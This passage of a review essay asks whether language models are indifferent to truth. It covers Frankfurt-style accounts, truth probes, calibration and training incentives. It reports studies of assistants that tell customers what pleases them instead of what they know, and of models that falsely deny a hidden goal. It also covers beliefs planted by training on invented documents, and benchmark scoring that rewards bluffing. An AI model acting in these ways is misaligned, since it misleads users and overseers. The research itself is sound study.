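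*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) describes a reply open to someone who concedes that assertion requires beliefs and intentions and that models have neither: what chatbots do can be called "quasi-assertion", and it may still pass on knowledge as assertion does. A passenger sent to the wrong gate by an airport loudspeaker has the same complaint whether an employee or a computer made the announcement. The paper quotes a question about such announcements: if one is an assertion when an employee makes it, why is it not one when a computer does?

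This seems the best reply where facts are concerned. A user who asks about a drug's side effects needs to know whether the answer depends on what the side effects are, and that question makes sense even if the answer isn't strictly an assertion. Apologies are different. Magnus and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot about an earlier wrong answer that had supposedly cost the user $130, and it replied that it was really sorry and that the user's trust was important to it. Such a reply is mainly about the speaker, so treating it as make-believe gives the user nothing to check in the world. They conclude that chatbot apologies are bullshit. Here the absence of a mind supports the charge, because an apology without regret misrepresents the speaker's own attitudes, just as Frankfurt's orator does.

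### Locating the fault in the answer

Gunkel and Coghlan agree that language models sometimes produce bullshit, but they want to identify it, as Cohen did, by the faults of the text rather than by the state of whatever produced it. The faults they list are "falsity, exaggeration, illogicality, damning shallowness, and pseudo-profundity". They think this approach avoids the comparison with a human mind and has two other advantages. First, it avoids calling all models wholly indifferent to truth, which is misleading because developers train some models to be correct, and these appear to track the truth. Second, it still counts the rubbish that even these models sometimes produce as bullshit.

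The other advantage of such an account is that it does not count everything a language model writes as bullshit. Wyatt, for example, asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a theory of truth, and it lists five that do not exist. He also asks Claude to referee a draft of his own, and it finds serious flaws that he had missed. Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to call both answers bullshit, but most people would call only the list bullshit.

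Gunkel and Coghlan do not work out a definition, so Wyatt supplies one: a statement offered as a contribution to some inquiry is bullshit if and only if it does not further any of the inquiry's aims. A statement is more likely to be bullshit if it is false, vague, trivial, irrelevant or made up. He then defines bullshitting as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. If a model is trained only on medical articles and always answers directly, it will probably produce bullshit when asked when Sally Hemings was born. A model trained on a large collection on early American history probably will not, if it answers only when it has the information.

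Wyatt's definition is easy to apply and sorts his two requests as most of us would, but it loses the distinction between error and indifference to truth that made Frankfurt's concept useful. If a station clerk carefully reads out a departure time from a misprinted timetable and the traveller misses her train, the answer has furthered none of her aims, so Wyatt must call it bullshit. Frankfurt would call it an honest mistake. The distinction matters in practice because a better timetable would fix the clerk's error but wouldn't help someone who makes up departure times without looking at one.

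Wyatt's definition also excludes some answers that ought to worry us. If a model tells every investor that the fund they ask about is sound, those who ask about sound funds get a useful answer, which by his definition is not bullshit, even though they were lucky to get it. Wyatt himself says that Gunkel and Coghlan's reasons are not decisive and that a more sophisticated account of the process might meet their complaints about truth-tracking and overgenerality. Fisher offers such an account.

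### Answering without checking

Fisher begins by summarizing Frankfurt's view in four conditions, which she takes from Stokke: bullshitters are indifferent to the truth, they are indifferent to what their audience believes, they intend to conceal that they are bullshitting, and bullshitting is incompatible with lying. Her example is a politician who tells a town that its people make it the wonderful place it is. He neither knows nor cares whether this is true or whether anyone believes it, as long as they think he means it.

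To adapt Frankfurt's concept to a machine, Fisher follows Hicks, Humphries and Slater in dropping the intention to deceive. She also sets aside indifference to the audience's beliefs, which a model without attitudes towards its users may satisfy automatically, and mostly leaves aside whether models can lie. She keeps indifference to truth, but defines it by the model's procedure rather than its attitude. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a request for facts with a claim that it has not first assessed as true or false. The definition covers only requests for facts, so it excludes stories and poems, where users do not expect reliable information.

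A model that simply generates one likely word after another bullshits by this definition, because, as far as Fisher can tell, nothing in that process assesses the resulting claim. She thinks language models work this way by default, so she accepts much of the charge. But she denies that they have to, and describes several guardrails that would stop them.

Some of these measures apply after the model has written its answer. The system holds the text back, compares it with online sources, and removes or flags whatever looks doubtful, much as a person says "I'm not sure, but". Others apply earlier, when the system detects that a question asks for facts. Instead of relying on the model's own answer, it issues a warning, points to an authoritative source or passes the question to other software. Fisher cites the connection between ChatGPT and Wolfram Alpha, which can calculate the distance between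 two cities from their coordinates, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches information from outside sources to use in its answer. Both were imperfect when she wrote, but she thinks ChatGPT no longer bullshits when such a process supplies its answer.

In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond, though she knew of no such event. The program described a summer gathering in 1992 where Major lost his footing at the water's edge and got soaked but stayed good-humoured. When she gave it the same prompt in November, it replied that there was no record of the event. This looked to her like the effect of a new check, but she adds that other users were still getting invented accounts. Since these programs choose their words partly at random, two conversations could differ in this way without any check.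 The example therefore illustrates what such a check would do, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT had one.

For Fisher, a model that checks its answers is not bullshitting, even if an answer is false or its source is bad. She treats a model with bad sources like people who sincerely repeat what they read in a bad newspaper, who are not bullshitters. She also imagines a model that checks its answers and releases only the false ones. In her view, it would be doing something like lying, but not bullshitting.

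Hicks, Humphries and Slater believe that a model consults a source only to sound more convincing. This does not matter to Fisher, because she asks whether the available information constrains the model's output. Her view seems right as long as the constraint is real. A system that checked every answer and then published it whatever the result would have "assessed" its claims, as her definition requires, but the truth would have no more influence on its output than before. Fisher's explanation, which treats the constraint as crucial, is therefore better than the wording of her definition.

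Fisher's definition has more trouble with answers from memory. People who say that Paris is the capital of France don't usually stop to assess the sentence. They remember it, and we don't think they are bullshitting, because they would have said something else if they had learned something else. A model may have learned the fact from its training text and may answer correctly for a similar reason. Fisher could insist that a model needs a separate check where a person does not, but she would have to explain why. Or she could count a truth-sensitive process inside the network as an assessment, but then some models may not be bullshitting even without guardrails. She leaves open whether her definition should also apply to people.

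### What ChatGPT is for

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, complains that Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan either fail to answer the Glasgow argument on its own terms or do so only in part. This is partly fair, because Fisher replaces Frankfurt's indifference with a missing procedure, and Gunkel and Coghlan propose a different concept of bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could accept what follows from either proposal and still maintain that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense.

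Routledge argues that their critique has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. He attributes these problems to how a language model functions, drawing on two theories of function. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so only pumping is their function. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, in a 2010 book on technical artefacts, define function in terms of plans for using a thing. Roughly, a thing's function is the capacity that makes such a plan work, provided people have good reason to believe it has that capacity.

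Both theories cast doubt on the claim that ChatGPT's function is only to produce convincing text. On Wright's theory, the program's function is the effect that explains why it is still there. Williams and Bayne argue that many of its uses exist only because it is informative often enough. If so, accuracy is more like the heart's pumping, which is its function, than its thumping, which is a side effect. A defender of the Glasgow argument can reply that customers keep a chatbot because its answers seem informative, whether or not they are. That is plausible for questions whose answers nobody checks, but much less so for computer code, which fails when the customer runs it if it is wrong. The program's function may therefore include accuracy for some tasks and only the appearance of accuracy for others.

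The theory of Houkes and Vermaas divides the function up further. A novelist who wants dialogue and a nurse who wants the maximum dose of a drug follow different plans, and only the nurse's requires accuracy. Hicks, Humphries and Slater might answer that all these uses require fluent, humanlike text. But a kitchen knife has to be sharp for every job, and being sharp is still not its purpose. However, the nurse cannot give ChatGPT the function of informing her just by adopting a plan. She also needs good reason to think the program is reliable about doses, and the invented references and court cases show how easily people assume this without good reason.

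These theories weaken the argument from design, but they cannot establish that models care about truth even in the functional sense, because a thing can fail to do what it is for. A broken smoke alarm, for example, still has the function of detecting smoke. The objection therefore leaves open how far a trained model's answers depend on what it represents as true.

Routledge (2025) calls for memorable concepts for particular kinds of bad output or use, instead of blanket moral judgements, in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a shorter article for Times Higher Education. He also thinks the rhetoric of bullshit does harm in universities. *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism* makes a similar complaint about two other critics of AI. The Glasgow philosophers can fairly reply that a general warning about how chatbots work does not prevent anyone from drawing finer distinctions.

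Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, also considers when the accusation is a good idea. He responds to a surge of headlines calling bullshit on AI, and requires anyone who joins in to understand what language models are, how they function and what they produce, and to be able to recognise bullshit. This is a sound standard for the headlines, but it is a weaker objection to Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who describe how the models work and define their terms. They may be wrong on either point, but showing this requires a further argument.

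### Effective belief and effective intent

The computer scientists Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also defend the charge in *Machine Bullshit*, but they look for intent and belief in the model itself. Bergstrom and Ogbunu had attributed the intent to the model's designers because they doubted that the model has beliefs in any ordinary sense. For Liang and colleagues, a model's "effective intent" is the outcomes it prioritizes, and its "effective belief" is how it internally represents reality. On this basis, they treat AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense.

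The researchers estimate a model's effective belief by presenting a statement as a multiple-choice question and recording the probability the model gives to the answer "true". They then compare that probability with what the model claims in conversation. They have no such direct measure of effective intent, so they infer it from behaviour. In their main experiment, an assistant helps a customer choose a product and has private information about whether the cheapest one has the feature the customer wants. Saying yes pleases the customer most. They conclude that the assistant has come to put approval ahead of reporting the truth if training for customer satisfaction makes it say yes more often when the answer is no or unknown, while its effective beliefs change much less.

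Liang and colleagues treat indifference as a matter of degree that can vary between versions of a model and between kinds of question, which answers the objection that the charge is too general. They do not count a model as indifferent if its claims closely follow its beliefs, even when those beliefs are false. They therefore disagree with Fisher about a model that sincerely repeats a falsehood from its training text without checking it. Fisher's definition counts this as bullshitting, while theirs counts it as an honest mistake.

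It also answers most of the objection about function. Liang and colleagues do not need to know what ChatGPT is for, because they ask what a finished model prioritizes. A model whose function is to inform people could still say whatever pleases them, and one from a careless company could report its beliefs faithfully. Liang and colleagues would lose this advantage if they inferred the model's intent from the goal of its training, as Hicks, Humphries and Slater infer it from the purpose of the design. They compare the model's beliefs with its claims to avoid this.

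Liang and colleagues set aside the objection that a model is not a speaker, but they don't answer it. Suppose a hotel installs a thermometer with an accurate sensor but rigs the display to show 21 degrees whatever the sensor reads. By analogy with their definitions, the sensor reading would be the thermometer's effective belief, a contented guest would be its effective intent, and its display would be unrelated to that belief. Yet the thermometer is not an agent, and the hotel is the bullshitter, if anyone is. A language model is far more flexible than a thermometer, and Williams and Bayne may be right that this brings it closer to being a speaker, but Liang and colleagues' definitions do not establish that. Their claim about agents in Frankfurt's full sense is therefore stronger than their method supports.

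They could drop that claim and keep nearly everything else. A guest deciding whether to open a window can reasonably object to a display that ignores the sensor, whatever we call the device. A customer can likewise object to an assistant whose claims ignore its own information, even without a theory of assertion. But this objection assumes that the multiple-choice probability is a fair guide to what the model represents as true while it is talking to the customer. If the model relies on something else in conversation, a gap between its claims and its measured "beliefs" may show only that the test measured the wrong thing.

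## Whether language models represent what is true

Frankfurt's bullshitter could let the facts settle what he says, but doesn't. A tourist who reads aloud from a phrasebook she cannot understand may say something false without ignoring anything she knows, and if she is indifferent to whether it is true, that is only because she cannot tell. Hicks, Humphries and Slater put language models in the tourist's position when they doubted that a chatbot's outputs connect to any internal representation. If they are right, a model has no knowledge to disregard, and the "effective beliefs" that Liang and colleagues measure are not beliefs even in a loose sense. The difference matters in practice because a model that lacks the facts needs better information, while one that has them and says something else needs different training.

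### Asking the model

The simplest way to find out what a model represents as true is to ask it and look at the probabilities of its possible answers, as Liang and colleagues do. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.72 and "false" a probability of 0.08, with the rest spread over other words. Its elicited belief is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. If a company does not disclose these probabilities, researchers can estimate them by asking the same question several times and counting the answers.

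A model's answer is better evidence of what it believes when it has no reason to answer differently. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) therefore defines a model's "default belief" as the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and checks for consistency using five answers to each question. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) remove the pressure from a prompt and check whether the answer changes. They also ascribe a belief to a model if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

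Even without pressure, a model's reply to a direct question may not show what it believes, since a model trained to give diplomatic answers may give one here too. We normally take an answer to reveal a belief because people who assert something present themselves as believing it. This raises the question of whether models understand that connection.

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. In *Assertion and Belief*, Anshun Asher Zheng and colleagues tested twelve models on such sentences. They used 200 simple propositions to build statements, told each model that a speaker had sincerely made one, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted Moore's kind of sentence less often than a harmless one ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and more often than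 a plain contradiction, which is also how people rank the three.

The researchers then kept the sentence but changed the situation. Robin now reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it, which is sensible. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not. For the harmless sentence, it rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. The models' judgement therefore depended on whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it, not just on the familiar wording.

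A further experiment suggests that this understanding is shallow. The models rated how likely Robin was to say various things in each of twelve situations. Separately, they judged which situations she might be in if she said Moore's sentence. Most models rated Robin as likely to assert what she believes, even against her evidence. But when the same models interpreted Moore's sentence, they often allowed situations in which, by their own ratings, she would not have said it. With reasoning switched on, they allowed 27 to 58 per cent of those situations, depending on the model family. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

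Models can therefore apply the rule that speakers should assert only what they believe. But every question was about Robin, so the experiments do not show whether models follow that rule themselves.

### Calibration

If a model's probabilities carry information about the world, they should match how often it is right, as they do in DeVilling's trivia example. Researchers call such a model calibrated. To test this, they group statements with similar elicited probabilities and compare each group's average probability with the share of its statements that are true. A common summary is the expected calibration error, Σ (nₖ/N) × |aₖ − cₖ|, where nₖ is the number of statements in group k, N is the total number of statements, aₖ is the share of statements in group k that are true and cₖ is the group's average probability. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

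In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. They also had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was correct, with encouraging results. This was early evidence that a model can have information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

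Calibration alone does not show that a model represents what is true. If half the statements in a test are true, a model that gives each one a probability of 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated, even though it cannot tell the true statements from the false ones. The model must also give higher probabilities to the true statements. Because these probabilities come from the model's answers, they are open to the same doubt as any other reply. Probes avoid this problem by using the network's internal activations instead.

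### Reading truth from activations

As a language model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. To build a truth probe, researchers run a model on hundreds of statements that they know to be true or false. They record the activations at the final full stop, where the whole sentence can influence them. They then look for 4,096 weights that make the weighted sum of the activations high for true statements and low for false ones.

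Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use a standard version of the probe in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. It estimates the probability that a statement is true as p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h)), where h is the list of activations minus its average and w is the list of weights. Researchers call w a truth direction because it can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

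Finally, researchers test the probe on statements it was not trained on. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, finds a truth direction with almost no training. He writes pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and subtracts the activations for the false sentence from those for the true one, which largely cancels out the shared topic. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds the direction that accounts for most of the differences. The calculation works without labels for which sentence in each pair is true, because swapping the two only reverses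 the sign of their difference, which stays on the same line. He needs labels only to decide which end of the line stands for "true", although he had to know the facts to write the pairs.

Such measurements easily go wrong. Vicidomini ends every sentence with a full stop and takes the activations there, so that the last symbol is the same in both sentences. When he left the full stop out, he was partly comparing the word "star" with the word "planet", and the direction scored slightly above chance even before the network had done any processing.

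His main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On 45 pairs of common facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, the single direction scored 0.938 and an ordinary trained probe scored 0.989. To check that this was not luck, he repeated the procedure 200 times with the true and false labels randomly swapped. These runs averaged 0.588, and none matched the real score. The scores fell to 0.792 for the direction and 0.854 for the probe on 250 pairs from CounterFact, which includes obscure facts such as the mother tongue of minor historical figures. The model correctly completed only about a third of a sample of these facts. Across fourteen small models from six families, ordinary probes scored between 0.644 and 0.903 on CounterFact.

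Vicidomini's results support the finding that the signal is strong for facts a model knows well and weaker for obscure ones. They do not support his further claim that, within each model family, the single direction loses less of the available information as models know more, since the two Gemma models and the two Granite models show the reverse. He is an independent researcher working alone with small models, but larger studies also find clear truth signals.

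### Where probes fail

The first truth probes date from 2023, when Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to separate true from false statements. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Collin Burns and colleagues found a direction in the activations that tracks truth without using labels, relying on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. This direction could identify the truth even when the model answered incorrectly. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then showed that a direction found on one topic often works on others.

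In 2024, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements they had been trained on. This is a serious objection, because a probe that works on "Paris is in France" but not on "Paris is not in Australia" cannot be detecting truth. In the same year, Lennart Bürger and colleagues traced the failure to a second direction in the activations, along which true and false statements swap positions when they contain "not". Vicidomini found the same pattern. His direction for affirmative sentences scored 0.981 on those sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, so it got the negated ones almost entirely backwards. A direction he built from both kinds scored 0.954 on negated sentences.

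Poulis and colleagues found that how well a probe handles negation depends largely on the layer it reads. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" got the negated versions backwards in layers 4 to 10, but classified them well in the middle layers. In the early layers, the direction that flips with negation accounts for far more of the difference between true and false statements than the general truth direction does. The two are about equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues used, and after that the general direction accounts for more. For simple facts, then, probes fail on negation at least partly because they read the network too early, before it has finished processing what the sentence claims.

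Other failures are harder to dismiss. Poulis and colleagues gave models statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82 on them, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. Probes for arithmetic worked on sums with one operation but did worse with two or three. The researchers tested only models with two to nine billion parameters and did not examine the models' answers. Still, their results suggest that these models represent the truth of remembered facts much more clearly than the truth of claims they have to work out.

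The same experiments also provide evidence on whether a direct question is a fair guide to what a model represents when nobody is asking. For simple facts, the truth direction changed a great deal when the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before the statement, and in some layers the old probe stopped working. The question may therefore partly create the "belief" it is supposed to reveal. But in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe trained on bare statements still worked when the statements appeared in a chat format, scoring 0.92 on a large Llama model and 0.99 on a smaller Qwen model. Direct questions thus seem to be a reasonable guide for simple facts, though this may not hold for every model and every kind of conversation.

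### What is true and what people say

True statements in a training set are usually also familiar, so a probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" might have learned to recognise common opinion. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* acknowledges that its probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. It also reports a test with falsehoods that people believed in the past. The direction that separated an era's beliefs from statements labelled false for that era was almost at right angles to the truth direction. This is some evidence that a model represents truth differently from what people once believed, but the truth probe may still track what people say today.

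Some of Vicidomini's results could support a sceptic's view. His direction scored 0.795 on CounterFact but only 0.656 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. He attributes the lower score to TruthfulQA's ambiguity, but a direction that partly reflected common opinion would also score lower there. Another possibility is that such a small model learned the misconceptions itself.

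In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and generally worked well on the others. However, the dataset labels "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. If the same probe works for statements about Frodo and about the boiling point of water, it may be detecting something closer to "correct according to the relevant texts" than "true of the world".

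Ying and colleagues also told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that false statements were the expected ones, and they labeled true statements as lies. Under these labels, a probe that detected literal truth should have scored close to 0, and one that detected conformity to expectations should have scored close to 1. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55, so they detected neither reliably. They did almost as badly when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. But a probe trained on all the material together did well on all of it, so the information was present and the narrower probes had missed it. Ying and colleagues conclude that some truth directions in models work across many subjects and others work only within one.

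The most informative experiments change what a model has learned and then test the effects. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated a false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One false claim was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. After this training, probes trained on unrelated general knowledge usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except when the false claim was absurd.

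The model also used the false temperature when the researchers asked it for a smart oven's software or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, so the change went well beyond repeating a sentence. It mostly kept to plausible planted claims even when told it had been trained on something false or when a second model argued against them for four turns. In the reasoning it produces before answering, Qwen3-32B noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. This is a direct example of a model distinguishing what people say from what it treats as correct.

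This result does not fully answer the sceptic, because thousands of the model's training documents gave the figure as 450°F. It does show that the probes follow what a model has learned, whether or not it is true, and that the model can use what it has learned in tasks where nobody mentions the claim. That is roughly what we expect of a belief, and it is enough for the question of indifference, because an honest speaker can be misinformed.

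Slocum and colleagues also tested putting the false claim in the model's instructions instead of its training. The standard probes again classified it as true, but the model often abandoned it under scrutiny. A probe can therefore classify a claim as true when the model is only going along with it. Another model, trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used the law to solve physics problems but could recognise it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so there may be no single answer to what such a model believes.

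### Decoding truth, using it and asserting it

All this evidence counts against the claim that nothing inside a language model represents whether a statement is true. It does not yet show that models care about truth even in the functional sense, because three different claims are easily run together:

- Truth is decodable from the model: an outside observer can tell from its activations whether a statement is true, or at least whether the model has learned it as true.
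- The model uses this information somewhere in its own processing.
- The model's assertions depend on it: if the model represented the opposite as true, it would say something else.

The evidence that truth can be decoded from language models is strong, at least for familiar facts. But an observer can decode information that plays no part in what a system does. A doctor may be able to guess a patient's age from an X-ray, for example, although that number plays no part in how the bones work. Most of Vicidomini's findings concern only what can be decoded. Even when he switched off parts of the network, he measured how readable the truth signal was afterwards, not the effect on the model's output.

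To show that a model uses a direction, researchers have to alter the activations along it and see what changes. Ying and colleagues did this with a smaller Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Pushing the activations along directions specific to one subject raised the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5 per cent. Pushing along the general truth direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07. The direction that best detects falsehoods across many subjects may therefore have little to do with how the model produces true answers. The effects were small, and changed the model's confidence more than its choice of answer.

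Whether a model's assertions depend on what it represents as true is the only one of the three questions that bears directly on indifference. In the hotel with the rigged thermometer, the display could keep showing 21 degrees even though an engineer could read the temperature from the sensor, and even if the sensor controlled the heating. Hollinsworth and colleagues give a real example of how much a model's assertions can differ from the information it contains. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. The transcripts had the same structure, but a probe could tell the false denials from the true ones almost perfectly.

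The experiments with planted facts come closest to testing this dependence. Stokke and Fallis ask whether a speaker would have said the same thing for the same reason had she believed the opposite, and Slocum and colleagues' models did not say the same thing once training had reversed what they represented as true. This is good but not conclusive evidence that assertions can depend on such representations in ordinary conditions. Training on the documents also makes their wording more likely, regardless of its effect on belief. Apart from the arguments against the planted claims, little in the tests would have led the models to say anything other than what they had learned, and Frankfurt's bullshitter may also give the right answer when nothing is at stake for him.

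## Whether training rewards truth

Chatbots often face an incentive to depart from what they have learned, because a false answer may please the user more. What they then say depends largely on what their training rewarded. DeVilling claims that truth "carries no gradient" when a model learns from human approval. But models also learn by predicting text and by having their answers marked automatically, and these methods reward different things.

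### Predicting text

Pretraining rewards a model for giving a high probability to whatever the author wrote, true or false. But it can still favour true statements, because mistakes tend to vary. If a hundred pupils multiply 17 by 24, those who get it right all write 408, while the others write many different numbers. A model that learns to multiply can predict every correct answer, but it would have to memorise the wrong ones one by one. The advantage disappears if the pupils who make mistakes all use the same faulty method, since a model can learn that method too.

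In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea on small models that he trained from scratch. He gave them 5,000 problems in arithmetic, algebra and calculus, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the training text, while in another every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

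The obvious way to measure the result is to check whether the model finds the correct solution more probable than the wrong one in the text. Krestnikov shows that this is misleading. Suppose a wrong solution can take ten forms. A model that merely copies the frequencies in its training text gives the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong form 5 per cent, so the correct solution wins easily although the model has no preference for it. He therefore added up all the wrong forms and calculated

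share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)).

A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50 per cent on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

With random errors, the correct solution had a share of 59.0 per cent in a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and 59.4 per cent on a different set of problems. In the misleading comparison, the correct solution won 87.4 per cent of the time, which greatly exaggerates the effect. When the errors followed one false rule, the share was 48.8 per cent, or 49.3 per cent among solutions of equal length, so the model had no preference for the truth. The pattern was the same in larger models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, where the correct solution's share was between 54 and 57 per cent with random errors and about 50 per cent with a single false rule.

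Truth kept its advantage over random errors even when it was outnumbered. With four wrong solutions to every correct one, a model that copied frequencies would give the correct solution a 20 per cent share, but the actual share was 36.1 per cent. Consistent errors did much better than random ones. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of comparisons, and at 80 per cent it did so in 90 per cent. Krestnikov also replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs. Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text preferred the true version slightly less than half the time.

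The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution. It lost to the correct solution, which got 55.6 per cent, and Krestnikov cannot explain why. He has also withdrawn the explanation in his title. He had argued that models prefer the truth because it takes less information to describe than a set of errors. If so, a false rule that requires the model to store more numbers should lose by more, but on the corrected measure it did not.

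These are tiny models trained mostly on school mathematics, so the exact figures are weak evidence about commercial systems. But the difference between scattered and consistent errors probably matters for those systems too. A model is unlikely to learn a wrong date from a typing error in one article when a thousand others give the right date, but a popular misconception appears in the same form in many articles. Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 invented documents were an extreme case of consistent error, since they all supported the same false claim. Pretraining therefore rewards truth to some extent, but only because true statements tend to agree with one another, which false statements can also do.

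Consistency does not help with isolated facts, such as the birthday of someone who is not famous. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when Kalai was born.

They argue that pretraining would lead to such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. A model that writes only valid statements could also be used to sort valid statements from invalid ones, by checking whether it gives them a high enough probability. Writing is therefore at least as hard as sorting. Leaving aside two terms that are usually small, they prove that

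rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting.

Nobody can tell true birthdays from false ones for people they have never read about, so a model that writes about those people will make mistakes. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This result assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated, which pretraining encourages. A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

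### Marking answers right or wrong

Marking a model's answers and rewarding the correct ones gives truth more weight, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it also encourages bluffing, for the same reason that students guess in exams. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model that is 30 per cent sure of its best answer scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points on average if it guesses, and 0 if it abstains. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the model has some chance of being right.

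If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess scores 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so the model does better to abstain. In general, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then pays exactly when the chance of being right is greater than t. The penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 75 per cent. (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that does not follow from the formula.)

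They looked at ten widely used tests of language models, covering science, mathematics, programming and general reasoning. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer with a made-up claim in it. Developers compete on such tests, so they have a reason to train models that guess. This is a plausible explanation of why hallucinations persist, but the tests show how the industry compares finished models, and are only indirect evidence about the rewards companies use in training.

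The argument also doesn't show that right-or-wrong marking is indifferent to truth. The best strategy under such marking is to give the answer most likely to be true, so the answers of a model that follows it depend on its evidence. By Stokke and Fallis's definition, such a model is not bullshitting about the question, because it tries to give the answer its evidence supports. But it gets no reward for revealing how weak that evidence is. Even when it has almost no evidence, as with an obscure person's birthday, the marking encourages it to name a date.

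### Which answers people prefer

DeVilling's claim concerns human approval, and researchers at Anthropic had tested something close to it two years before he wrote. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public collection that Anthropic had gathered to train helpful assistants. For each pair, people had chosen the answer they preferred. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or more in line with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to people's choices, using the formula

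P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)).

Here φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's weight. The fitted formula correctly predicted people's choices for 71.3 per cent of pairs that were not used to fit it.

People were more likely to prefer an answer if it was truthful or if it agreed with the user. If two answers were otherwise equal, a single feature raised the chance that people would choose an answer from 50 to at most about 56 per cent. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone predicted choices better in some versions of the analysis. So approval did favour truth in these data, contrary to DeVilling's claim, but it also favoured agreement and confidence. GPT-4 labelled which answers were truthful, and it may have missed the same errors as the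 people did.

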